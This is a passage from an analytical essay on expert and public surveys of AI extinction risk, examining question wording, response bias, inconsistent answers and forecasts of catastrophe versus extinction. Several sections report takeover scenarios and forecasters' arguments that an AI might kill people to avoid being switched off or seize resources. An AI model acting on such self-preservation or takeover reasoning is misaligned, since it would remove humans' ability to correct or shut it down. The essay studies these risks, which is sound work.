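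A takeover easily fits the survey's phrase. Gradual disempowerment is harder to classify because it has no clear beginning and each step may look voluntary and sensible. For example, a company might let an AI system set its prices, then choose its suppliers, then run its board, because competitors that did so earned more. Some respondents will see the end of this process as severe disempowerment, while others will see it as similar to today's dependence on electricity, which people could not give up either.

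Which version of the question covers a scenario also depends on how one reads the wording. The table shows which versions cover each of five futures when the wording is read as literally as possible.

| Future | Extinction or severe disempowerment? | Due to inability to control AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills everyone | Yes | No, the AI worked as its users wanted |
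| AI systems take over and kill everyone | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take over and leave people alive but powerless | Yes | Yes |
| Firms and governments hand over decisions until nobody can take them back | Depends on what counts as severe | Unclear, since people gave up control willingly |
| A dictator uses obedient AI to rule for good | Unclear, since one human still has power | No |

The general version covers the first future and possibly the last, while the control version covers neither, so it is strange that respondents gave higher answers to the control version.

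The time limit in the 100-year version is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment than to extinction. Extinction happens on a date, at least in principle, so a respondent can say whether it would come before 2123. Gradual disempowerment might begin in 2040 and become irreversible in 2150, and both dates could be disputed. One respondent might count this case because it began before 2123, while another might leave it out because it wasn't yet irreversible.

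About half of the 2023 respondents had already rated the eleven scenarios, which may also have affected how they interpreted "disempowerment". In one scenario, AI systems with the wrong goals become powerful and "reduce the role of humans in making decisions". In another, automation leaves most people "economically powerless". A respondent who had just considered those two could count less severe outcomes as disempowerment than someone who had not. AI Impacts chose at random who rated the scenarios, and the anonymised data are public, so anyone could check whether the two halves answered the direct questions differently.

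### Who answered, and who didn't

Another common objection is that the people who answered these surveys were unrepresentative. In 2023, 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted responded, so the views of the other 85% are unknown.

Grace and colleagues reply that a 15% response rate is normal. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The AI Impacts FAQ adds that another large survey of AI researchers, published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't protect against bias, because other surveys with similar rates have the same problem.

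A better reply comes from public information the team gathered on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Women were 66% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people working in industry were 61% as common. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, so Mitchell was right that senior people tend to ignore the email.

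None of these gaps explains much of the 5%. Respondents in industry and in universities both gave a median of 5% on the direct questions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either sample. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in North America and Europe, so more responses from people who had studied in Asia would, if anything, have raised the numbers.

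This comparison can't detect differences of opinion between people with similar recorded characteristics. Two professors in the same country with the same number of citations may disagree about AI risk, and the one who finds the subject silly may delete the invitation. The invitation didn't mention risk, but it linked to earlier rounds and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so a curious recipient could find out that the survey covered it. Dietterich declined after reading the questions. In 2024, AI Impacts offered non-respondents a quick way to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve people used it, and two of them included the consequences they expected from such research among their reasons.

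Bias can also raise the estimates, since people who work on AI safety know the survey and like to take it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports answers from a heavily self-selected group, a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before the event, they gave a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered form of the general question, three times the ESPAI mean. The comparison is loose because the year and the answer format also differed, but it suggests that the ESPAI sample isn't made up mainly of people like them.

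#### People who gave up partway

Some critics suspect that sceptics start the survey, see questions about extinction and leave. Few people can have done this in 2023, because 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. In its FAQ, AI Impacts considers a worst case in which the 5% who dropped out were the least worried people, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the direct question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

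The same defence doesn't work for the 2022 round, because only 73% of respondents finished. If the missing 27% had all been the least worried, the true median would be around the 32nd percentile of the recorded answers, which is probably well below 5%. A better argument for the 2022 results is that the dropout rate fell from 27% to 5% in the next round, while answers to the direct questions stayed almost the same. If many sceptics had dropped out in 2022, keeping them in the next round should have lowered the figures.

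Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentions extinction.

#### Funding and affiliation

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which back work on existential risk, funded the research. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher who studies effective altruism's influence on AI debates, told Scientific American that some people in AI are uncomfortable with the focus on existential risk and think it comes at the expense of other issues. Grace responds in the FAQ that much of the money went to paying respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. She argues that it would be weird to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

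She also reports a rough test of whether the organisers' names attract particular kinds of respondents. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI. Every combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. This wasn't a proper experiment, because she was trying to raise the response rate and changed other things at the same time, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

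These replies address the suspicion that money or reputation distorted the answers, but they don't really address their influence on which questions get asked. All three direct questions concern the same worst outcome, extinction or severe disempowerment, and none covers the probability of a disaster that kills a hundred million people but leaves the survivors in control. Researchers who worry mainly about that kind of disaster can't say so in their answers, and readers can't use the results to compare the two worries.

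#### People who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' strongest evidence against self-selection comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". According to the FAQ, people who chose "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times) gave a median of 5% on the direct questions, the same as all respondents. People who had thought so little about the topic are unlikely to have taken the survey because of it, so the 5% probably doesn't come from campaigners.

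This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who can't remember thinking about the subject give the same median as the whole sample, then the 5% doesn't reflect much expertise. These respondents know how to train a neural network but have no special knowledge of how a civilisation might lose control of one. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a separate survey, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

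Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the direct questions. Grace and colleagues note that a similar pattern in the five-category answers could arise because thinking makes people more worried or because worried people think more.

The preprint and the journal version both include a larger gap for the same contrast, which is almost certainly an error. According to one table, 71% of those who had thought a lot gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table gives the first group a median of 5% for the same outcomes, which is impossible if 71% of them answered more than 10%.

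The totals show that the 71% is wrong. The first table has 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject and 621 who had thought little. If 71% of the first group and 34% of the second answered above 10%, that makes about 1,000 people. Only about 1,025 people in the whole sample of 2,704 answered 10% or more, which leaves about 25 among the roughly 970 others. Most of those others had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought, and it isn't believable that under 3% of them answered 10% or more when the groups on either side were at 34% and 71%. The 71% should be ignored, and the 9% against 5% on the direct questions is better evidence that people who have thought more give higher numbers.

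Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before they answer, and the survey doesn't require them to justify their numbers. Grace doesn't claim that they do, but gives two reasons for asking anyway. First, people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, which would have been reassuring if true, and the answers show that it isn't. Second, governments that decide whether to speed up or regulate a technology already rely on guesses about the future, usually without admitting it. The first reason holds up well because it requires only that the answers be honest, not accurate. The second is weaker because quick guesses are a poor basis for such decisions, and Grace herself warns against acting on the exact figures. She would rather they prompted urgent and more dedicated analysis, and Dietterich similarly wants funded research that carefully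 assesses each risk and benefit.

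## How much the wording changes the answers

AI Impacts assigns the three versions of the direct question at random, so comparing their answers tests the effect of wording. For some pairs of questions, one answer should also logically be lower than the other.

An outcome can't be more probable than a broader outcome that includes it. Rain on Tuesday, for example, can't be more likely than rain at some point that week. If every respondent followed this rule, the mean probability for the narrower outcome would exceed the mean for the broader one only through chance differences between groups of respondents. The 2023 survey has three pairs of outcomes in which one includes the other, or nearly does.

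| Narrower outcome | Broader outcome | Mean, narrower | Mean, broader | Narrower minus broader | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment through inability to control AI | The same through any AI advances | 19.4% | 16.2% | +3.2 | 1.2 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment within 100 years | The same at any time | 14.4% | 16.2% | −1.8 | 1.1 |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | Any "extremely bad" impact of HLMI | 16.2% | 9% | +7.2 | below 0.9 |

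A plus sign in the fifth column means that the answers break the rule. They follow it only for the 100-year deadline.

### Loss of control and the deadline

The standard error shows how much of a gap could be luck in who ended up in which group. For one group it is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of their number, and for a gap between two separate groups the squares of their standard errors add up. Grace and colleagues give standard deviations of 23 points for the general version, 26 for the control version and 22.2 for the 100-year version:

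- Control against general: √(26²/661 + 23²/1,321) ≈ 1.2 points
- General against 100-year: √(23²/1,321 + 22.2²/655) ≈ 1.1 points

The control version's lead of 3.2 points is 2.7 standard errors, a gap that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The control version also led in the 2022 round, by 4.8 points with a standard error of 2.7. Combining the two rounds, weighted by precision, gives a lead of about 3.5 points with a standard error of 1.1. This is fairly solid evidence that people give higher numbers when the question mentions human inability to control AI.

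The result is weaker evidence about how individuals reason, because nobody saw both versions. It implies only that some respondents would have contradicted themselves if AI Impacts had shown them both, not how many. For example, everyone might add three points when the question mentions loss of control, or one person in ten might add 32.

The published figures suggest that the control wording raised answers that were already fairly high, without making many unworried people worry. The share of people answering 10% or more differs by only about four percentage points between the two versions, with a standard error of 2.4, so that difference could be due to chance. The higher answers differ more, with the top quarter starting at 29% for the control version and 19% for the general one.

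One likely reason is that a specific cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that people gave a higher probability to a California earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than a thousand people than to such a flood anywhere in North America. Similarly, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" is a more specific cause than "future AI advances."

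Some respondents may also have misread the control version, whose wording is easy to take as a conditional question: "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is extinction or disempowerment?" Suppose someone sees a 20% chance that humans can't control AI, and a 50% chance of disaster if so. The correct answer is 10%, but someone who misread the question would answer 50%. A few such misreadings in every hundred answers would produce most of the gap, and the resulting answers would mostly be high, which fits the pattern.

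Another possibility is that some people who got the general version answered for extinction alone, and that mentioning loss of control would have reminded them of disempowerment. If so, part of the 3.2 points is probability of disempowerment that the general version missed, and the higher answer is the better one. No published figure separates this explanation from a misreading or from the effect of a vivid story.

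The breach of the rule for nested outcomes also weakens an argument by Katja Grace in AI Impacts' FAQ. She reasons that if some people give at least 5% to the risk at any time, others at least 5% to the risk within a century, and others at least 5% to a more specific version of the problem, then the whole group must think the total risk is at least 5%. Her argument works only if respondents follow that rule. The same reasoning would take the control version's median of 10% as proof that the median for the general version is at least 10%, but that median is 5%. The claim of "at least 5%" holds only because the people who got the general version gave a median of 5% directly.

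Answers to the 100-year version are consistent with the rule, and respondents probably took some notice of the deadline, though the evidence is mixed. The mean is 1.8 points lower than for the general version, a gap of 1.7 standard errors, which chance alone would produce in about one survey in eleven. The share answering 10% or more was 41%, compared with 47% for the general version, a difference of about 2.4 standard errors.

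Taken at face value, the means imply that almost 90% of the risk falls before 2123, though the margin of error allows anything from about three quarters to all of it. That would be reasonable for people who expect HLMI around the middle of this century, because the most dangerous period would then come well before the deadline. The means would also look roughly like this if many respondents hardly noticed the deadline in the question's last five words.

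The same survey contains a far bigger inconsistency about dates. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI) by 2047, but even odds of "full automation of labor" only by 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ so much. They note that people answering about jobs had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time, and that only the HLMI question told people to assume science would continue without major disruption.

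Even the way people are asked for a date affects their answers. Those asked for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving gave a forecast of 17 years, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave a forecast of 34. The rise of a fifth from mentioning loss of control is modest by comparison. Some changes of wording have no measurable effect. When AI Impacts added research on biased AI to the examples of safety research it gave half of the respondents, that half wanted society to prioritise safety research about as much as the other half did.

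### Why the direct question gets more than "extremely bad"

The 7.2-point gap between "extremely bad" and the general direct question is much too large to be due to chance. AI Impacts hasn't published a standard deviation for the five-category answers, but it can't be above 29 points, because the answers lie between 0 and 100 and have a mean of 9. Even with a standard deviation that high, the gap's standard error is below 0.9 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The 100-year version of the direct question leaves out every catastrophe after 2123, but its mean is still 5.4 points above the mean for "extremely bad".

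The outcomes are only approximately nested, because the direct question also covers catastrophes from AI weaker than HLMI. But weaker AI would have to account for much of the risk to explain the whole gap. If respondents were certain that HLMI will arrive, catastrophes it caused could contribute at most 9 of the 16.2 points, leaving at least 7.2 for weaker AI. If they saw only a 50% chance of HLMI, it could contribute at most 4.5 points, leaving at least 11.7 for weaker AI, nearly three quarters of the total.

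Some people may believe that. The definition of HLMI is so demanding that a system could fail to meet it, by being worse than people at plumbing for example, and still be extremely dangerous. But it would be an odd view for the average respondent. Doubts about whether HLMI will ever exist also make the gap harder to explain, because they should lower the direct answer.

#### Five boxes or one

The form of the answer is a more promising explanation. Someone with no idea what to say may spread 100% evenly over five categories, which puts 20% on the worst one. Asked about a single outcome, the same person may write 50%. Psychologists call the surplus of 50% answers the "fifty-fifty blip". In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021), *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, found that the blip was less common with numbers than with words, though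 they tested how people interpret other people's probabilities.

Each respondent who switched from 20% to 50% would add 30 points, so 24% of respondents would have to switch to produce a gap of 7.2 points in the mean. That many can't have switched, because only about a quarter of those who got the general version answered roughly 20% or more. The middle 90% of answers runs up to 70%, so some of that quarter must have answered 70% or more. If one person in ten switched, that would account for 3 points of the gap. People who do have a view may also be drawn towards an even split, though less strongly, and that could account for more.

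Every explanation based on format has a problem, because the formats were the same in 2022, when the two means (14% and 15.7%) were only 1.7 points apart. An effect of the answer format alone should have been about equally large in both rounds. The gap's increase to 7.2 points is also unlikely to be chance, since the increase has a standard error of at most 2.5 points.

Something else must also have changed. In 2022, 559 people answered the five-category question but only 149 answered the general direct one, so the averages came from partly different people. AI Impacts also mentions that the 2023 survey changed "the order and flow of the questions" and gave some participants new questions.

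#### What respondents had just read

The new scenario ratings came before the five-category question, and that order could have affected answers in more than one way. If the ratings had made respondents think of milder harms, probability should have moved from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad". But the mean for "on balance bad" rose by only one point between 2022 and 2023, while "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" each gained three. That looks more like a general shift away from extreme outcomes than a reclassification of disasters.

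The direct question comes at the end of the survey, when respondents have had more time to think about what could go wrong. In 2023 about 1,320 of them also read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable machine gives you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want" and will prefer to keep itself in existence and acquire resources. Reading this may well make extinction seem more likely than it did a few pages earlier. AI Impacts chose at random who read the argument, so comparing the direct answers of readers and non-readers would measure its effect. The argument couldn't explain the change since 2022, though, because respondents also read it in that round.

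Rounding probably affects the answers less than format or order does. Most people answer in round numbers, and the published interquartile ranges reflect this. Widths of 19, 29 and 19.9 points would result from quartiles of 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20%. A respondent who believes 7% might write 5% for one question and 10% for another. Such rounding can easily double a median, but it goes in both directions and mostly cancels out in a mean. It could produce a gap of 7.2 points only if people consistently rounded down by a lot in the five-category question and up by a lot in the direct one.

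The most likely explanation is therefore that the single answer box encourages higher answers, and that the changed order of the 2023 survey widened the gap by lowering answers to the five-category question or raising answers to the direct one. How much each contributed is unknown. The gap does show that the two questions are not interchangeable measures of the same belief.

### Why equal medians settle so little

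Grace and colleagues based their interpretation of "extremely bad" on the similarity between answers for that category and answers to the general direct question. Both had a median of 5%, but this is weak support because so many people choose that number. If fewer than half of respondents answer below 5% and fewer than half answer above it, the median is exactly 5%, whatever the other answers are. In 2023, two questions had this median even though 38% of respondents answered 10% or more to one and 47% did to the other.

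Two questions can also have equal medians even though the typical respondent answered them differently, as in this invented example with five respondents. Both cases have the same set of answers to the direct question, but different people give them.

| Respondent | "Extremely bad" | Direct answer, case A | Change, case A | Direct answer, case B | Change, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 50 | +50 | 1 | +1 |
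| Ben | 5 | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| Chloe | 5 | 1 | −4 | 5 | 0 |
| David | 10 | 5 | −5 | 22 | +12 |
| Emma | 25 | 22 | −3 | 50 | +25 |
| Median | 5 | 5 | −3 | 5 | +1 |
| Mean | 9 | 16.2 | +7.2 | 16.2 | +7.2 |

Both cases reproduce the real 2023 medians and means. In case A, four of the five people follow the rule for nested outcomes, and Ana's answers alone create the gap, perhaps because she wrote 50% to mean that she didn't know. In case B, most people give the narrower outcome the same probability or a higher one. These are very different findings about how researchers think, but the published summaries don't distinguish between them.

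Nobody seems to have published a person-by-person comparison of the actual answers, although the data would allow it. Grace and colleagues compare only group results in the preprint and the journal paper, and AI Impacts' FAQ and results page don't compare individuals' answers either.

The published figures set a minimum for how many people gave a higher answer to the direct question than to the one about "extremely bad" outcomes. Those who got the general version of the direct question are a random part of the full sample, so about 38% of them should have put at least 10% on "extremely bad". On the direct question, 47% of them answered at least 10%, so at least 9%, or about 120 people, must have moved from below 10% to 10% or more. For the control version, the minimum is about 13%. The true shares could be much larger, because this method misses anyone who moved from 1% to 5%, or from 10%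 to 40%.

Matching each respondent's answers across questions would also help show how severe they consider these outcomes. A respondent might put 2% on "extremely bad", 30% on "on balance bad" and 20% on extinction or severe disempowerment. If they were consistent and had only HLMI in mind, they must have counted most of that 20% as merely "bad", which would suggest that they were thinking of disempowerment and considered it less terrible than extinction. A large group of such respondents would be the best evidence in the ESPAI that people distinguish between extinction and severe disempowerment. If most respondents had instead given the same number for "extremely bad" as for extinction or severe disempowerment, that would suggest they either saw the outcomes as identical or were just being consistent.

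### Odds of one in 30 million

Changing how members of the public give their answers has moved estimates of AI extinction risk far more than anything in the ESPAI. The evidence comes from an experiment that accompanied the forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The team's full 2023 report includes a survey of 912 college graduates, in which the median participant gave a 2% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 and a 5% chance from any cause.

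In a follow-up with the same sample, the researchers first gave ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million for extinction by AI and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause. The estimate for AI had fallen from 2%, or 1 in 50, by a factor of 600,000.

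The researchers had changed two things at once, the examples and the use of odds. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers argued about which mattered more. One thought that percentages make people think of everyday chances between about 5% and 95%, while odds remind them of lotteries. Another suspected that the examples mattered more and proposed testing the two changes separately, by showing one group the risk of lightning as a percentage and another group odds for common events only, such as a die landing on five. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, wrote that the size of the effect had surprised the team. He expected it to be smaller among experts, who mostly had views on the subject already.

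No one appears to have tried the same treatment on AI researchers. Even a smaller effect could be very large. If the treatment lowered their answers by a factor of only 1,000, a median of 5% would become 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000.

Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that researchers who answer 5% mean a tiny probability. A person who believes 0.0001% but feels they must enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant minuscule numbers. The effect is extreme and, to her knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers aren't necessarily more reliable. If thinking about rare events lowered estimates, people who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower numbers than others, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher.

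The point about whole numbers is the weakest, because the graduates did what Grace finds hard to imagine. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5% in one format and 1 in 15 million in the other. They probably had no definite number in mind and built one from cues in the question, rather than holding a tiny probability and entering it wrongly. If so, answers of 10% and 50% aren't strange either. The point about people who have thought more is better, but anyone who reads about AI risk comes across other people's percentages, which can anchor their answers just as the lightning example can.

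She is right that the low figure deserves no special trust. Taken literally, the median participant thought AI was a third as likely to wipe out humanity this century as a random newborn was to become president. The rarest example the report mentions was 1 in 10 million, and anyone who thought extinction was less likely than that example had to give an even smaller number. In both formats, participants who had no estimate of their own seem to have taken one from the question.

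The experiment gives reason to doubt the exact level of AI researchers' 5%, and weaker reason to doubt comparisons between questions with the same format. An anchor that raises every answer to the direct question would leave the order of the three versions mostly unchanged. It would more seriously distort any attempt to split the 5% into extinction and disempowerment. Someone who puts extinction at one in a million and disempowerment at one in a hundred can hardly express that difference in an answer box that encourages round percentages.

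### The Harvard audience

Small changes to the direct question can together have a large effect on the answers. On 11 March 2026, Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, surveyed the audience of a public event about Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median in the 40–60% band before the event, compared with 5% for the general version of the ESPAI question in 2023.

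Self-selection probably explains much of that difference, and AI progress since 2023 may explain some of it. Few people in the audience resembled the ESPAI's respondents. Eight were faculty or academic researchers in any field, 45 worked outside academia and 13 had retired.

Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". The ESPAI question has no such condition, so its respondents could allow for government intervention. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 40% without intervention and 10% with it, and considers intervention as likely as not. She would answer 25% to the ESPAI question and 40% to the Harvard version.

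The answer format also differed. People chose one of seven bands instead of writing a number: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% and above 95%. Five of the seven lie above 20%, where only about a quarter of the ESPAI answers fall. The middle band was labelled "roughly a coin flip", an obvious choice for anyone unsure. Kestin and Soares then calculated averages by replacing each band with its midpoint. An answer of exactly 5% belongs in the 5–20% band, so it would count as 12.5%. If the ESPAI researchers had given the same opinions in this format, their median would have risen from 5% to 12.5%.

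Comparing answers from before and after the event avoids these problems, because the same people answered the same question twice. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it, though some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. An hour of talk and discussion moved the average by about six points, slightly less than the difference in answers when the ESPAI asked the same researchers about the worst outcomes in two ways.

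## Surveys that fix a death toll or another threshold

A survey team can avoid many of these problems by asking separately about levels of harm defined by numbers of deaths. Respondents then don't have to decide whether a pandemic with a billion victims is "extremely bad", and readers can compare the answers for a billion deaths with the answers for extinction. Several teams have asked about AI in this way since 2008. But most of their respondents were skilled forecasters, people who study risks to humanity, or specialists in AI safety and policy, and few were typical machine learning authors, so their answers can't simply replace the ones missing from the ESPAI.

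### Three death tolls in 2008

In July 2008, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal survey. For each of eight kinds of disaster, they guessed the chance that it would kill at least a million people, at least a billion people, or everyone before 2100. The table shows the median answers for six of the eight, from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008).

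| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Billion ÷ extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Molecular nanotech weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 2 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% | 7.5 |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 10 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |

In the median estimates, AI was the least likely of these six to kill a million people but tied for most likely to kill everyone. Taken literally, the medians mean that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill the rest. This is somewhat plausible, because a natural pandemic slows as it runs out of people to infect, while a hostile superintelligence could keep looking for survivors. The question also covered only superintelligent AI, so it left out terrorists using a weaker system to design a virus,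 one of the more obvious ways for AI to kill millions of people without killing everyone.

The equal medians are weak evidence for all this, because 5% is such a common answer. Sandberg and Bostrom also excluded blank answers from the medians, although some respondents may have left a box blank to mean zero, and they advised readers to treat the results with caution. When invited to add other risks, several respondents suggested a totalitarian world government, which doesn't clearly fit any of the three death tolls.

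### Superforecasters and AI experts in 2022

Karger and colleagues describe the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which also produced the odds of one in 30 million from members of the public. It took up much more of its participants' time. From June to October, 169 people made forecasts, explained them in writing and argued about them in teams. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. The rest were experts on various risks, including only about 30 on AI.

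The organisers defined an AI catastrophe as AI causing the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and AI extinction as AI reducing the population to below 5,000. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published these medians:

| Group | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
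| | Catastrophe ÷ extinction | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| | Catastrophe ÷ extinction | 17.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Superforecasters considered a catastrophe 5.6 times as likely as extinction by 2100, so about 82% of their probability of catastrophe was for disasters that at least 5,000 people survive. For the AI experts, the share was 75%. These shares are approximate because they come from comparing medians, and with only about 30 experts, a few different answers could change the result noticeably.

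In both groups the ratio is much higher for 2030 than for 2100. That makes sense if AI in the next few years could help start a terrible war or pandemic but couldn't kill the survivors. The superforecasters' ratio of 100 is weak evidence, though, because it depends on a median extinction probability of one in a million, and people are bad at telling such small probabilities apart.

The ratio of the chance of catastrophe to the chance of extinction was also much lower for AI than for most other dangers. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of causing extinction, a ratio of 54. For engineered pathogens, which the organisers surveyed separately after the tournament, the ratio was 80. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely to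 kill nearly everyone. Which of the two dangers ranks higher therefore depends on the threshold a survey uses.

The teams' written arguments explain why the ratio isn't closer to 1. Sceptics of extinction wrote that the logistics would be extremely challenging, that people would defend themselves, and that millions live so remotely that killing them would take an AI great effort for little gain. Others answered that an AI might kill people to stop them switching it off, or use up resources they need to live, and that it might have to succeed only once. The point about remote people applies to extinction but hardly to the 10% threshold, so a forecaster who accepts it should have a high ratio.

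The forecasters who were best at predicting other people's answers had much higher ratios. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to award a prize, so the organisers rewarded participants partly for guessing what the others would say. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median for catastrophe was 1.82%, close to the 2.13% for all superforecasters. But their median for extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for the whole group, so the ratio was 21. For the top fifth of AI experts, a group of five people, it was 12.5. It's unclear how much weight these higher ratios deserve. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at guessing what other superforecasters thought, which could mean that they know one another well.

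Unlike the ESPAI's five-category question, none of these forecasts assumed that advanced AI would exist. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the probability of extinction by 2100 if AI able to replace human labour fully and cheaply, or something equally transformative, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from about 0.2% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. But the later question didn't define extinction or require AI to be the cause, so part of the increase may have come from the wording.

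### Sceptics and worriers

The two groups in the tournament disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The experts' median was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and nearly eight times for extinction. Their accuracy on near-term questions gives little reason to prefer either group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares their forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It finds that the groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress.

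Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people from each side of the argument for a follow-up study in April and May 2023, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given AI extinction by 2100 a probability below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI, and the team expected them to answer more than 10%. This selection built in a large gap between the groups, so the medians can't show how common either view is. They're more useful for comparing how each side divides the risk between extinction and other extremely bad outcomes.

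Rosenberg and colleagues mainly asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. They defined that as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", meaning that world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. They also asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years, and about a set of bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below 4 out of 10.

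| Outcome | Sceptics | Concerned | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| More than 60% of people killed, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
| Any of the bad outcomes, before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the bad outcomes, within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The sceptics considered mass death about eight times as likely as existential catastrophe, while the concerned group considered it only 1.6 times as likely. One sceptic, called Blake in the report, put the chance of AI killing 60% of people at 1.5% and described that threshold as "a far, far lower bar than extinction". He thought AI would make individuals and small groups much more dangerous, but doubted that an AI would want to kill everyone. People in the concerned group mostly seem to have pictured an AI that would probably kill everyone once it was able to kill most of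 humanity.

The two groups' answers about particular outcomes before 2100 differ even more. The concerned group's median was 12% for an AI causing extinction intentionally, 3% for an AI causing it by accident and 0.5% for people causing it with AI. These add up to 15.5%, which is 44% of the group's 35% for all the bad outcomes. The sceptics' medians for the same three routes add up to 0.06%, less than 1% of their 7.6%. Medians shouldn't strictly be added, but the contrast is too large for that to explain it. For human misuse of AI causing a large fall in well-being, the sceptics gave a higher median than the concerned group, 4% against 2%. The groups therefore differed in the kind of harm they expected as well as the amount, and almost all of the harm the sceptics expected this century fell short of extinction.

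The groups' totals over a thousand years, 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group, are close but differ in the timing and severity of the harm they cover. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100 and gave later centuries medians of 3% (2100 to 2200) and 1% (2200 to 3023). The sceptics gave those periods 12% and 20%. They expected AI to become powerful more slowly, and their median year for AI displacing humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future" was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Humanity can recover from a fall in population or well-being, so the sceptics could have reached 30% mainly through such disasters, while the concerned group reached 40% largely through extinction. The close totals therefore don't show that the groups agree about irreversible harm.

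Even people who spent weeks on these questions could misread a definition. One sceptic doubled their forecast for existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.2%, partly because they realised that a collapse this century would count if it was nearly certain to lead to extinction later. That person's group spent a median of 80 hours on the project, whereas respondents to an ordinary survey see a definition for a few seconds.

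### The 2026 forecasts

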